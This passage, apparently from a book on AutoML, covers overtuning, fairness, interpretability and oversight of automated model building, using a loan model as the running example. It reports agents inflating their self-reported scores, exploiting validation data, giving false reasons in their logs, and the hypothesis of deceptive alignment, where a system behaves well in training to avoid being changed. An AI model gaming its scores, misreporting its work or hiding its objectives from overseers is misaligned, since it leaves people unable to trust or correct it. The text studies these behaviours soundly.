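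Schneider and colleagues calculated these percentages without the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the true result by less than 0.001 (on a scale where accuracy, for example, runs from 0 to 1), because dividing by so small an improvement makes no sense. The severe cases are therefore about 6% of all runs. The excluded runs may contain more searches that ended below their starting point, because in some of them no later leader beat the first configuration. On the other hand, a severe case can be trivial in practice, because a search that gains 0.002 in accuracy and then loses it counts as severe.

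Overtuning is also a poor reason to avoid tuning. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a procedure that tries only one configuration, with a true error of 35%, and so cannot overtune. A second procedure tries ten, and its true error falls to 20% before rising to 22%. It has overtuned, but it still ends with a much lower error than the first.

### What reduces overtuning

Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 runs of random search in more detail to find out what affects overtuning. The runs covered four types of model and ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, and each run had 500 trials. The table converts their statistical estimates into changes in the odds of any overtuning (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't).

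| Change | Effect on the odds of overtuning |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one validation set | 25% lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 38% lower |
| 5,000 rows of data instead of 500 | 47% lower |
| CatBoost instead of a regularized linear model | 5 times as high |

More trials also raised the odds of overtuning, but the effect leveled off as the search went on. Bayesian optimization overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost about a quarter less when it did, perhaps because its surrogate model smooths out some of the noise.

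Another remedy is to draw a new split between training and validation data for every configuration, so that the whole search doesn't depend on a single set of validation cases. This helped when the program tested each configuration on one validation set and measured AUC, cutting the odds of overtuning by 23% and leading to better final choices. Across all the settings, however, it made overtuning slightly more common. Stopping the search early helped only a little, possibly because it can also keep the program from finding a better configuration.

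Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 thesis by Lévesque, who found that reserving extra data to choose the final model led to worse models, because it left less data for the search.

Overtuning is a small risk for a lender with a large table. If it holds back a fifth of the Home Credit table for validation, that is about 61,500 loans, enough that luck barely affects the measured error. But if the lender with only fifty finished loans in a new country holds back ten, a single lucky prediction changes the measured error by ten percentage points.

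### When an agent runs the search

An agent can also write the code that calculates its own score, which adds new sources of error. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that compete in old Kaggle contests. Toledo and colleagues had earlier found that such agents often failed to submit their best model. The share of runs that won a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if each final submission had been chosen by its test score instead of its validation score.

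Luck was only one of the causes. Some agents reported their own scores and found ways to inflate them. Bugs in the code made some models look better than they were, and different attempts used different random splits, so their scores were not comparable. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a similar gap, particularly when an agent's attempts share little information. It suggests that the gap might grow with the number of validation methods the attempts use, but does not test this.

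The AIRA2 system uses a separate program to score the agents' models, and the agents see the score but not the correct answers. It splits the labeled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to score models during the search and 10% to pick the winner. With this arrangement, longer searches kept helping. The system ranked above 81.5% of the human entries on average after 24 hours, and above 83.1% after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the overfitting in earlier work came from noisy evaluation and not from agents memorizing data. Their method keeps a fifth of the labeled data out of training, which Lévesque's result suggests a lender with few loans could not spare.

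Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, also found little overfitting in ordinary searches by agents. They had one agent search for a good model using validation scores. A second agent summarized the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a third rebuilt the model from only the summary and the training data. A summary that short can specify a type of network and a few settings, but not the quirks of thousands of validation cases. If the rebuilt model performs as well as the original, the strategy cannot depend much on those quirks. On eight datasets, 32-token summaries largely reproduced the original results.

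In another experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. This limits how far the validation score can mislead. Suppose the agent makes up to $T$ attempts and the validation set has $n$ cases. With a small allowed chance $\delta_j$ of being wrong, the measured error of the model that made the $j$th improvement differs from its true error by at most

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

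$N_j$ is the number of sequences of yes-or-no answers that could have led to that improvement. With 50 attempts and 5,000 validation cases, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. The agents did at least as well with yes-or-no answers as with full scores.

But when the agents had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximize the validation score by any means, 38 of 102 checkpoints performed more than 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data. These gains disappeared when another agent rebuilt the models from short summaries. The rebuilding test identified every checkpoint where the agents had exploited the validation data, and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

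An agent can also gain access to the answers by accident. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which used recordings of Quran recitation, the report on failed cases included the correct answers, so a better score could have come from a better algorithm or from memorized answers. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the answers from the report, kept about 40% of the recordings out of the search and scored the final programs themselves. A bank that lets an agent edit its loan script would likewise need to store the validation loans where the agent cannot read them.

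### When predictions change the data

Testing a model on fresh data shows whether its score came from luck or memorization, but only if the model has no influence on those data. This holds for a fixed set of past loan records, but not for a news site whose recommender keeps learning from its readers. The recommender's accuracy can improve because it has learned more about readers, but also because it has changed their interests and driven away those who are hard to predict.

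Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Many learning algorithms do not take this route even when it would improve their scores, because they adjust to the error on the current prediction and do not trace how that prediction affects later data. The incentive to take this route is present but hidden, and Krueger and colleagues showed that adding an outer loop can reveal it even if the measure of success stays the same.

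Their first test is a forecasting problem. In every round the learner forecasts two random numbers, both of which average zero, so the intended forecast is zero for each. But whenever the learner's forecast for one number is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the average squared errors over many rounds are:

| Steady forecasts | Error on first number | Error on second number | Total |
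|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just over 0.5 and 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The second strategy gets a better total by making the world easier to predict. A learner does worse on the test the more it uses this strategy.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
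|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always brings 1/2 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has learned to pursue later reward, which its designers did not intend, and it fails the test.

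Simple learners without an outer loop almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that regularly replaces the weakest learners with copies of the strongest. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner's own rule was as short-sighted as before, but the outer loop selected learners whose earlier actions had led to better results. Failures were more common when the outer loop acted more often, and in larger populations, where an unusually cooperative learner is more likely to appear and be copied.

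The outer loop could have this effect even when it compared the learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop picks up a correlation between cooperation and reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so its current reward tends to be higher.

Two further experiments with the game separated the possible causes. A different outer loop produced failures only when it added up rewards over more than one round. Q-learning, a common method with no outer loop, failed in 10 of 30 runs because of the correlation, though only from specially chosen starting conditions. Meta-learning is therefore not the only way to reveal a hidden incentive.

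### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted what each reader would click on, and the site put one article at the top. Readers of the same type as that reader then became more interested in the article's topic, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the topic already interested them.

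The researchers compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 trained by population-based training, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Population-based training improved accuracy faster. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and the interests drifted further overall. Among networks with more than 60% accuracy, it produced more drift than separate training did at the same accuracy. Below 60%, it produced less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

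The researchers had built drift into the simulation, so some was bound to happen. They found that the outer loop increased it. This experiment did not tune any hyperparameters, so copying the better networks was enough to cause the increase.

The proposed fix is context swapping. Each learner works in its own copy of the environment for one step and then moves to the next copy. If a learner gives up some reward now to improve its environment, another learner gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to select that behavior. In the forecasting test and the game, context swapping cut failures to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

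In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift. It mostly made learning harder for the networks without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this case because the copies of the site diverge. Swapping then moves a network that has learned about one set of readers to another set with different interests.

All of these are toy settings. The learner in the game is a single adjustable number, and the simulated readers follow two simple formulas. Follow-up tests seem scarce, so the size of the effect in a real service is unknown. But the mechanism is plausible for lending. Suppose a bank ran twenty loan models at once and every quarter replaced the least accurate ones with copies of the most accurate. A model that rejected all applicants whose repayment was hard to predict could look very accurate, because those applicants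 would never get the loans that could show it was wrong.

### Searched networks and attacks

A search can also sacrifice properties that the score doesn't measure. Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, tested whether networks found by architecture search are easier to attack than hand-designed ones. They compared networks from ten search methods, including DARTS and ENAS, with seven hand-designed networks on three sets of small images. The searched networks were often slightly more accurate.

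Networks designed by automated search were also generally more vulnerable than hand-designed ones to all five kinds of attack in the study. An attacker might change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to fool the network, corrupt its training data, or plant a hidden trigger that causes errors. The other two attacks copy a network by querying it many times, or work out whether a particular image was in its training data. One experiment tried to fool the networks with altered versions of 1,000 images. More than 300 fooled seven searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled all seven hand-designed ones.

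Pang and colleagues think the cause of this vulnerability is the shortcut that most methods use to reduce the computation in architecture search. These methods judge a design after very little training, which favors designs that learn quickly at first. In such networks, small changes to the weights or the input have smooth, predictable effects on the loss. This helps the training algorithm find improvements, but it also helps an attacker find input changes that cause errors. The searched networks tended to be wide and shallow, with many skip connections, which fits this explanation. In some of the tests, networks drawn at random from the search space did not share the pattern of vulnerability, which suggests that the cause is how the search selects designs rather than the parts available to it.

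The researchers then modified the DARTS network by making its cells deeper and replacing skip connections with convolutions. In the hardest version of the altered-image attack, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 65.6%. But the modified network was more vulnerable to another attack, losing more accuracy than the original when its training data had been corrupted.

*On Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by another team, also found that a network's vulnerability to altered images depends heavily on how its parts are connected. It concluded that a suitable layout can provide some protection even without training the network on deliberately altered examples (adversarial training).

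Later work acted on that finding by adding resistance to attack to the search objective. According to *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022), such searches usually produce networks that do better under adversarial training than hand-designed networks or those found by ordinary searches. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) reports that using very different cells at different depths produced networks with both high accuracy and strong resistance. Automation therefore doesn't inevitably produce the weakness that Pang and colleagues found, but a search that scores only accuracy after brief training does not select against it. All of these studies used image networks, so they provide little evidence about boosted trees for loans.

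### Can a program optimize fairness?

When a score leaves out something important, adding it is a limited remedy, as fairness shows. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023), by a team that includes developers of Auto-sklearn, reviews AutoML systems that optimize a measure of fairness alongside accuracy.

Most of these measures compare groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires the same approval rate in every group:

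$$P(R = 1 \mid A = a) = P(R = 1) \quad \text{for every group } a,$$

where $R = 1$ means that the model approves the application and $A$ is the applicant's group. Equalized odds instead requires the same error rates. Among applicants who would repay, the model should wrongly refuse the same share in every group, and among those who would default, it should wrongly approve the same share.

A model can satisfy such a measure without treating anyone better. Suppose two groups each include 100 applicants who would repay their loans:

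| Model | Wrongly refused in group 1 | Wrongly refused in group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Alternative A | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Alternative B | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both alternatives close the gap, but A does so by refusing another 20 good customers in group 1, which benefits nobody in group 2. A program that also maximizes accuracy would select B, but B may not exist if the data on group 2 are poor. Weerts and colleagues accept that a search for accurate models would rarely return anything as extreme as A. They worry more about milder versions, which are hard to notice.

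Demographic parity has a similar weakness. A bank could equalize approval rates by approving the applicants in group 2 who are least able to repay. This would improve the measure but hurt the group it was meant to protect, because many of those borrowers would default and damage their credit records.

The data can also be unfair in ways that no calculation reveals. Equalized odds treats the recorded outcomes as correct. Weerts and colleagues give the example of models that predict reoffending but learn from arrest records, which reflect where the police looked as well as who broke the law. A model can have equal error rates on such records and still be unfair. Several common fairness measures also cannot all be satisfied at once, so someone has to choose between them, and the choice depends on why the groups differ and how each kind of error affects people.

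Luck is again a problem when groups are small. If a validation set contains 50 applicants from one group who would repay, and the model refuses 20% of such applicants on average, the measured refusal rate has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. Noise tends to make groups look more different than they are. But a search through 100 models can also find one whose gap is small only by chance, and will rank it higher as a result. Weerts and colleagues warn that models which meet a fairness limit on the validation data may therefore break it on new data.

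Automated tuning can still help make models fairer. In some tests, ordinary tuning with a fairness limit has matched or beaten algorithms designed for fairness. It also works with many types of model. A program can return a range of models instead of one, each with the best accuracy available at its level of measured fairness. A bank could then see how much accuracy it would have to give up to narrow a fairness gap, and discuss that choice with the people it affects.

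Users may trust the result too much. They may assume that a system with a fairness setting has also chosen the right fairness measure, and examine its model less carefully than one built by hand. The system also optimizes for whatever task it is given. Weerts and colleagues point out that a city could use the same technology to find welfare fraud or to find people who qualify for welfare but have not applied. Measuring the fairness of the fraud model would not show which project the city should choose.

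### Could a search produce a model with a different goal?

All the faults so far concern what a search selects. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked whether the selected model might itself run a search for something other than what its developers wanted.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights. Most image classifiers are not, because they compute an answer without comparing alternatives. But a network could in principle learn to plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one that best meets an internal objective. They call such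 a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that they use to mean "below", because it operates one level below the training algorithm.

They give two main reasons why training might produce one. The first is variety. If a system faces only a few situations, training can teach it a good response to each. If it faces a huge number, a general ability to work out a response may be cheaper. They express this with a simple model. Training has a total effort $P$ to spend on $N$ situations, each of which needs a different response. Giving the network an internal search of strength $x$ costs $f(x)$, and whatever is left is divided among the situations. The best choice is

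$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right).$$

Suppose each unit of internal search takes 50 units of training effort and improves the response to every situation by 1. With 10 situations, using those 50 units to train the responses directly would improve each by 5, so direct training is better. With 1,000 situations, it would improve each by only 0.05, so internal search is better.

The second reason is that training often favors simple solutions. A method for solving mazes can be shorter than the full list of turns through one long maze, so a training process that favors short descriptions might find the method even if it only ever used one maze. Other pressures work in the opposite direction. For example, if the network has to answer quickly, ready-made rules have an advantage over a search.

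A system's internal objective might differ from the intended one because training checks only how the system behaves on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door is red. The objectives "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might skillfully navigate to a red object instead of the door. A validation set drawn from the training mazes would not reveal the problem, however large it was.

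They also describe a more worrying case, deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to avoid being changed. The system would need an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights, some understanding of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end at some point. A good score would then be no evidence of a good objective, since such a system would aim for a high score to avoid being changed.

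### How this differs from meta-learning

Meta-learning also produces optimizers, but intentionally. VeLO's developers, for example, set out to find an algorithm that trains other networks. A mesa-optimizer would appear unintentionally in a network trained for a task such as playing a game or driving a car, because searching helped with that task. Meta-learning adds an optimizer one level above ordinary training, whereas the one Hubinger and colleagues describe would be a level below, inside the network being trained.

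The border between meta-learning and mesa-optimization is not always clear. Some meta-learning researchers train a network on so many tasks that it learns to adapt to a new one without changing its weights. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered this work the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. They also suggested that architecture search might make mesa-optimizers more likely. A program that must design networks for many problems with a single policy is under pressure to keep that policy compact, and a search procedure is one compact solution.

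TabPFN shows how hard it is to tell whether a particular network is an optimizer. Its forward pass serves as an inner loop, and it adapts to each new table. But the definition above depends on what happens inside the network, so good predictions alone do not show that TabPFN searches for anything.

### Objections to the argument

Hubinger and colleagues raise many of the difficulties themselves. Their case is theoretical, and they offered no experiments because they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They stated that the systems of that time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Optimizers had no general and precise definition, and researchers could not see inside networks well enough to check for them. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that every situation needs a completely different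 response, when real situations have a lot in common.

They also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children. They warn that the analogy does not hold in detail. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly.

Training that rewards efficiency might also select against deceptive alignment, because a system that pursues one objective while watching for chances to pursue another has to do extra work. Hubinger and colleagues accept this but note that the extra work could be small compared with the work a difficult task already requires.

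How much the internal search matters is also uncertain. An agent with the simple rule "move toward red" would fail in the maze with blue doors just as surely as one that planned its route to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent but unsafe objective. Internal search would mainly affect how capably the agent pursues the wrong objective. The agent with the simple rule might get stuck behind the first wall, while the one that plans could find its way to the red object through an unfamiliar maze.

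## What can people see of how software built a model?

An analyst who asks how software built the bank's loan model could be asking about the finished model, the way it learned, or the search that selected it. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate four levels of interpretability, which the table applies to the loan model:

| Level | A question at this level | Where to look |
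|---|---|---|
| The final model | Why does it refuse applicants who left the mortgage question blank? | Its predictions, and how they change with the input |
| The learning algorithm | Had the boosted trees stopped improving when training ended? | Learning curves, which plot the error as training goes on |
| The AutoML system's choice | Why did the search pick boosted trees over logistic regression? | The log of trials |
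| The AutoML system across datasets | Does this program usually do well on credit tables? | Benchmarks such as AMLB |

A bank can have good information about one level and none about another. The search might return a readable decision tree with ten leaves but no explanation of why it beat the alternatives. Or the bank might have a complete log of 500 trials that led to a stacked ensemble nobody can follow. Lindauer and colleagues expect different people to care about different levels. Experts in the subject, such as credit officers, mainly want to understand the final model. Data scientists also want to know why the system chose it, and researchers are often more interested in what each hyperparameter does.

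To explain the refusals of applicants with a blank mortgage entry, the analyst has to examine both the final model and the search that produced it. Examining the model reveals that it treats −1 as a sign of risk, and examining the search reveals whether it ever tried another way of handling blanks. If someone coded the blanks as −1 before the search began, the log of trials will not include that decision.

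### Looking at the finished model

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one column. To make one for the number of mortgages, software gives all $n$ borrowers the same value $v$ in that column, leaves their other columns alone, and averages the model's predictions $f$:

$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the rest of borrower $i$'s row. It then repeats the calculation for other values of $v$. If the average predicted risk is about 8% for zero, one or two mortgages and 15% for −1, the model is penalizing blanks. But an average can hide opposite effects. If a blank raises the predicted risk of young borrowers and lowers that of older ones, the plot may be flat. Drawing a separate line for each borrower would show both effects.

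Shapley values explain a single prediction. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among the players who earned it together. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 26% risk of default, compared with 8% for applicants in general, and only two facts about this applicant are unusual:

| Facts included | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8% |
| Blank mortgage entry | 12% |
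| Low income | 14% |
| Both | 26% |

The blank entry adds 4 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes after low income, so its Shapley value is the average, 8 points. Low income adds 6 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes after the blank entry, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the whole 18-point difference. They describe how the model uses a blank entry, but the model could still be wrong about the people who leave one.

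*XAutoML* (2022) presents a tool that combines such displays for the results of several AutoML systems. It can also imitate a complicated model with a small decision tree, as Prior Labs does with TabPFN-3. The user sets the maximum number of leaves, and a bar shows how closely the tree matches the original. A smaller tree is easier to read but usually a worse match, so a bank that relied on it could explain refusals by rules the real model doesn't follow.

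### Looking at the search

The simplest record of a search is a table of trials with their configurations and scores. *XAutoML* lets users open any pipeline in this table and see the data after each step. Some of its test users spotted steps that did nothing useful this way. Another display plots the values tried for one hyperparameter over time. Random search produces an even scatter, while a program that learns from its results gradually concentrates on a few values. A third display is a map that places similar pipelines close together. If new trials keep landing in old clusters, searching longer will probably bring little improvement.

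The tool also ranks hyperparameters by importance, using a method called functional analysis of variance (fANOVA). It fits a model to the recorded trials, predicts the error across the search space, and calculates how much of the variation comes from each hyperparameter. Here is an invented search space with only four configurations:

| | 10 leaves | 100 leaves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.01 | 20% | 22% | 21% |
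| Learning rate 0.1 | 26% | 32% | 29% |
| Average | 23% | 27% | 25% |

The four errors have a variance of 21 around their average of 25. The averages for the two learning rates, 21 and 29, have a variance of 16, so the learning rate accounts for 16/21 of the total, or 76%. The number of leaves accounts for 4/21, or 19%. The remaining 5% comes from an interaction between the two settings, because extra leaves raise the error more at the higher learning rate.

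Shapley values can divide the benefit of tuning in a similar way. If tuning raised the loan model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.77, they would split the gain of 0.03 among the settings that changed.

A good search doesn't sample its search space evenly, which weakens all of these calculations, as Koster and Sigrist noted of their own estimates. Suppose the program tries a learning rate of 0.1 twice, gets poor results, and spends its next 50 trials comparing numbers of leaves at 0.01. In those 50 trials, the number of leaves explains all the variation because the learning rate never changes. An analyst who concluded that the learning rate didn't matter and raised it to 0.1 would add 6 to 10 points to the error.

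fANOVA partly corrects for this because it gives both learning rates equal weight. However, its predictions for 0.1 would still depend on just two trials. The problem is less serious for questions about the region where the search spent its time.

Uneven sampling also distorts comparisons between types of model. If the search ran 95 trials on boosted trees and five on neural networks, it had far more chances to find good settings for boosted trees. A log showing that boosted trees performed best would then be weak evidence that they suit the bank's data better. A bank that wants reliable explanations could run some extra trials chosen at random, as SMAC does, but this would use computing time that could go towards finding a better model.

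### What makes people trust an AutoML model

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, tested how extra information affects trust. They gave 20 students with machine learning experience printed screenshots of an IBM system that had built four models to decide on loan applications. Every student saw a basic packet, which included performance measures, and one packet with an additional display. The additional display was a set of charts of the input data for half of the students and a diagram of how the system had created new features for the other half. Students saw the two packets in random order.

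Three of the 20 students said they would put one of the models into use when they had only the basic packet, and 16 said so when they also had one of two extra displays. Average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and self-rated understanding rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The two displays had similar effects.

The same students ranked 27 kinds of information by how important each was for trust. Performance measures came first, followed by charts of performance and an account of how the system had prepared the data. The model's hyperparameters and the method of tuning them came last. These students therefore had little interest in most of the third level of Lindauer and colleagues' scheme, although professionals who are responsible for a model might rank it differently.

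The *XAutoML* study had 36 participants, including data scientists, AutoML researchers and experts in other fields. They first saw the output of an ordinary AutoML program in a notebook and then used the new tool. Their average trust rose from 2.77 to 4.00 out of 5, and their average agreement that they had enough information to decide whether to use the model rose from 2.43 to 4.26. Everyone used the tool second, so some of the increases may have come from spending more time with the same results.

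Neither study shows that the added trust was warranted. Drozdal and colleagues had students judge the same models with and without the extra display, but did not test whether the models deserved to be used. The tasks in the *XAutoML* study checked whether people could find information in the displays, not whether they could recognize a bad model. Lindauer and colleagues also note a finding by the tool's developers that users with little knowledge of machine learning tended to overestimate how well they understood a model.

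### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, measured something closer to oversight. They gave 11 data scientists a table of census data, a model that predicted who had a high income, and one of two explanation tools. Five used a tool that calculates Shapley values, and six used a model that adds up a separate effect for each column, which makes the effects easy to plot. The researchers had altered the data to include common problems, and they asked questions that pointed toward those problems.

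| Problem | What the data scientists faced | How many identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | An age of 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Change over time | A question about using a model of 1994 incomes today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant columns | Two columns that both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
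| Arbitrary categories | Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Unexplained errors | A request for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The first result is worrying for the loan model, because badly filled-in missing data could also cause its refusals. Seven of the 11 participants missed the problem, even though the false ages made the model's predictions spike at 38 and the researchers asked specifically about age and income. Everyone in the experiment had a tool, so it can't show whether the tools helped, and the models did not come from an AutoML system.

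Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some favored using a model even after noticing something suspicious, or after seeing explanations the researchers had deliberately made nonsensical. More experienced people did this less often.

Explanations can make people worse at finding mistakes. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) describes an experiment in which 150 online workers guessed which wrong label a model had given. Showing them a visual explanation lowered their average accuracy by roughly 10%.

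A more recent experiment, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), got better results with displays of a chat model's internal activity during a conversation. People who saw the displays became better at anticipating and judging the model's behavior, while those who did not became more confident but no more accurate. Chat models differ too much from loan models for the result to apply directly, but it suggests that a well-chosen display can improve judgment as well as confidence. A bank could test whether its own displays improve judgment by planting known faults in a practice model and counting how many its analysts catch.

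### How people use AutoML at work

For *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML in their jobs. Six of them, including one who worked on credit scoring, said they built models by hand for the most important projects so that they could justify the choice of model and its settings.

One of the six, a researcher, gave a system the highest score for visibility because it saved every run and let him inspect each network, but he said of the networks it designed, "I got no idea what it's doing." He felt he could not sign off on a model without hands-on experience of building it. His case fits the distinction between seeing a process and understanding it, although an interview can't show whether the models he built by hand were safer.

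Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 users about how they worked around the limits of their tools. Some called AutoML a "double black-box", because it hides how the model was chosen as well as how the model works. They had found several ways to check it:

- A software engineer at a finance company compared new credit scores with those from the previous model and investigated large differences.
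- An engineer at a social network checked whether the learning curves made sense.
- A researcher at another social network sampled several searches and compared the models they had found.
- Six people made their own charts, often because clients could not understand the ones the software produced.

The comparison with earlier credit scores takes little work and is likely to catch a gross error, such as reversed labels. But it would also flag a new model that corrected an old mistake, and it would miss a mistake that both models shared, such as treating blank mortgage entries as a sign of risk.

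Both sets of interviews are small and include only people who had used AutoML, so the six who built by hand do not show how common that is among all users. The interviews took place between 2019 and 2022, and the tools have changed since then.

### Does automation hide choices or record them?

Critics argue that building a model by hand forces people to stop and think. An analyst deciding how to handle blank entries in mortgage applications may look at some of the applications and notice that the form was confusing. A program that tries three ways of handling the blanks and keeps the best one never prompts anyone to discover this. Lindauer and colleagues hope that manual development gives experts several points at which to stop a bad project. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much.

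The opposing argument is that manual work often leaves a poor record. An analyst may try a dozen ideas, drop ten and remember only the reasons for the final choice, but a program can save the configuration and score of every trial. One product manager told Xin and colleagues that if he left his job, he could hand over the tool's reports and say, "here's all the history." A data scientist at a travel company examined 50 models in a project where a team working by hand had managed two or three. His software also wrote documentation for legal compliance.

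The interviews give each side some support. Xin and colleagues' participants spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of those tasks by hand, so they still had many occasions to question the data. One used an AutoML run as a quick check of data quality and went back to the data by hand if it turned up anomalies. But the data scientist who praised his 50 models also said that his tool detected leakage only when a column matched the outcome almost perfectly, so he still had to look for subtler leaks himself.

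Complete records are also less common than advocates of automation assume. In *Interpretable by Design*, Assolin, Feitosa and colleagues (2025) surveyed AutoML tools and reported that only five documented both how their algorithms were related and which hyperparameters they used, although their own table lists six. Even fewer provided full logs and detailed error reports. The researchers were promoting their own tool, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of other tools.

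*Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) examined eight AutoML tools for use in hiring and found that they often left no trace of actions that affected fairness. Narayanan judged the interfaces by simulating what a business user would do, without observing real users.

People also make some decisions outside the search, so a log of 500 trials would not show why the bank left out loans from before 2010 or removed the borrower's address. Pfisterer, Thomas and Bischl (2019) suggest that AutoML systems show intermediate results to users and take their reactions into account. This would restore some of the pauses whose loss critics regret, but only if people used them to examine the results. The students who ranked tuning information last might not have done so.

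The evidence therefore partly supports both arguments. Automation can save rejected alternatives that an analyst would have forgotten, but a saved trial only records what the program did and how it scored, not whether the choice made sense. The critics are right that someone still has to judge that, but none of these studies tested whether people catch more faults when they build a model by hand than when they use AutoML.

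### Checking an agent's decisions

When an agent also prepares the data, people have fewer occasions to look at the data themselves. But the agent can also write down a reason for each decision, which an ordinary search does not do. Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 such systems in *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*. All relied mainly on final performance to judge their results. Twenty had some form of intermediate check, but none had a reported systematic measure of whether each decision was sound.

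Du and colleagues propose a separate evaluator that reads the agent's log, code and results after a run. It scores each decision on criteria such as suitability, consistency with earlier decisions and risk. They tested it on 125 decisions from five tabular datasets, with faults planted in 75 of the decisions, such as preparing the data before splitting off the test set. The evaluator caught 68 of the 75 faults and wrongly flagged five of the 50 sound decisions. It did worst on a table of German credit data, where it missed three of 15 faults. All three were subtle errors in how the agent had converted categories into numbers.

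These results are little evidence of how well the evaluator would work in practice. The paper describes a language model as the judge, but later states that the tests used fixed rules with added random noise. Faults were also unusually common in the tests. If only 20 of 1,000 real decisions were faulty, an evaluator with the same error rates would catch about 18 of them and raise 98 false alarms. About five of every six warnings would be wrong, and an analyst might soon stop reading them.

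Another test covered the agent's stated reasons in 60 short passages. The evaluator classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 27% for a language model without the same checks. The evaluator did worst on the 12 passages where the stated reason did not match what the agent had done, recognizing only six. An agent's log could therefore contain every edit along with false reasons for making them.

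Du and colleagues suggest a more direct check, changing one decision and rerunning the later steps. If the loan agent wrote that coding blanks as −1 improved accuracy, an analyst could fill the gaps another way, retrain the model and compare the results. Du and colleagues tested this with simulated changes in performance, so their test doesn't show how often such reruns would expose a false reason. Each rerun also tests only the effect on the score, so the analyst would still have to find out why applicants left the question blank.

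## What do rules require when no person made the choice?

A bank may have to explain the design of its loan model in writing even if a program chose most of it. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give reasons for their key design choices. US bank supervisors recommend something similar, but their guidance is voluntary. Neither the Act nor the guidance deals specifically with choices made by an automated search, so it is unclear whether "it scored best" is a good enough reason.

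### What EU developers have to write down

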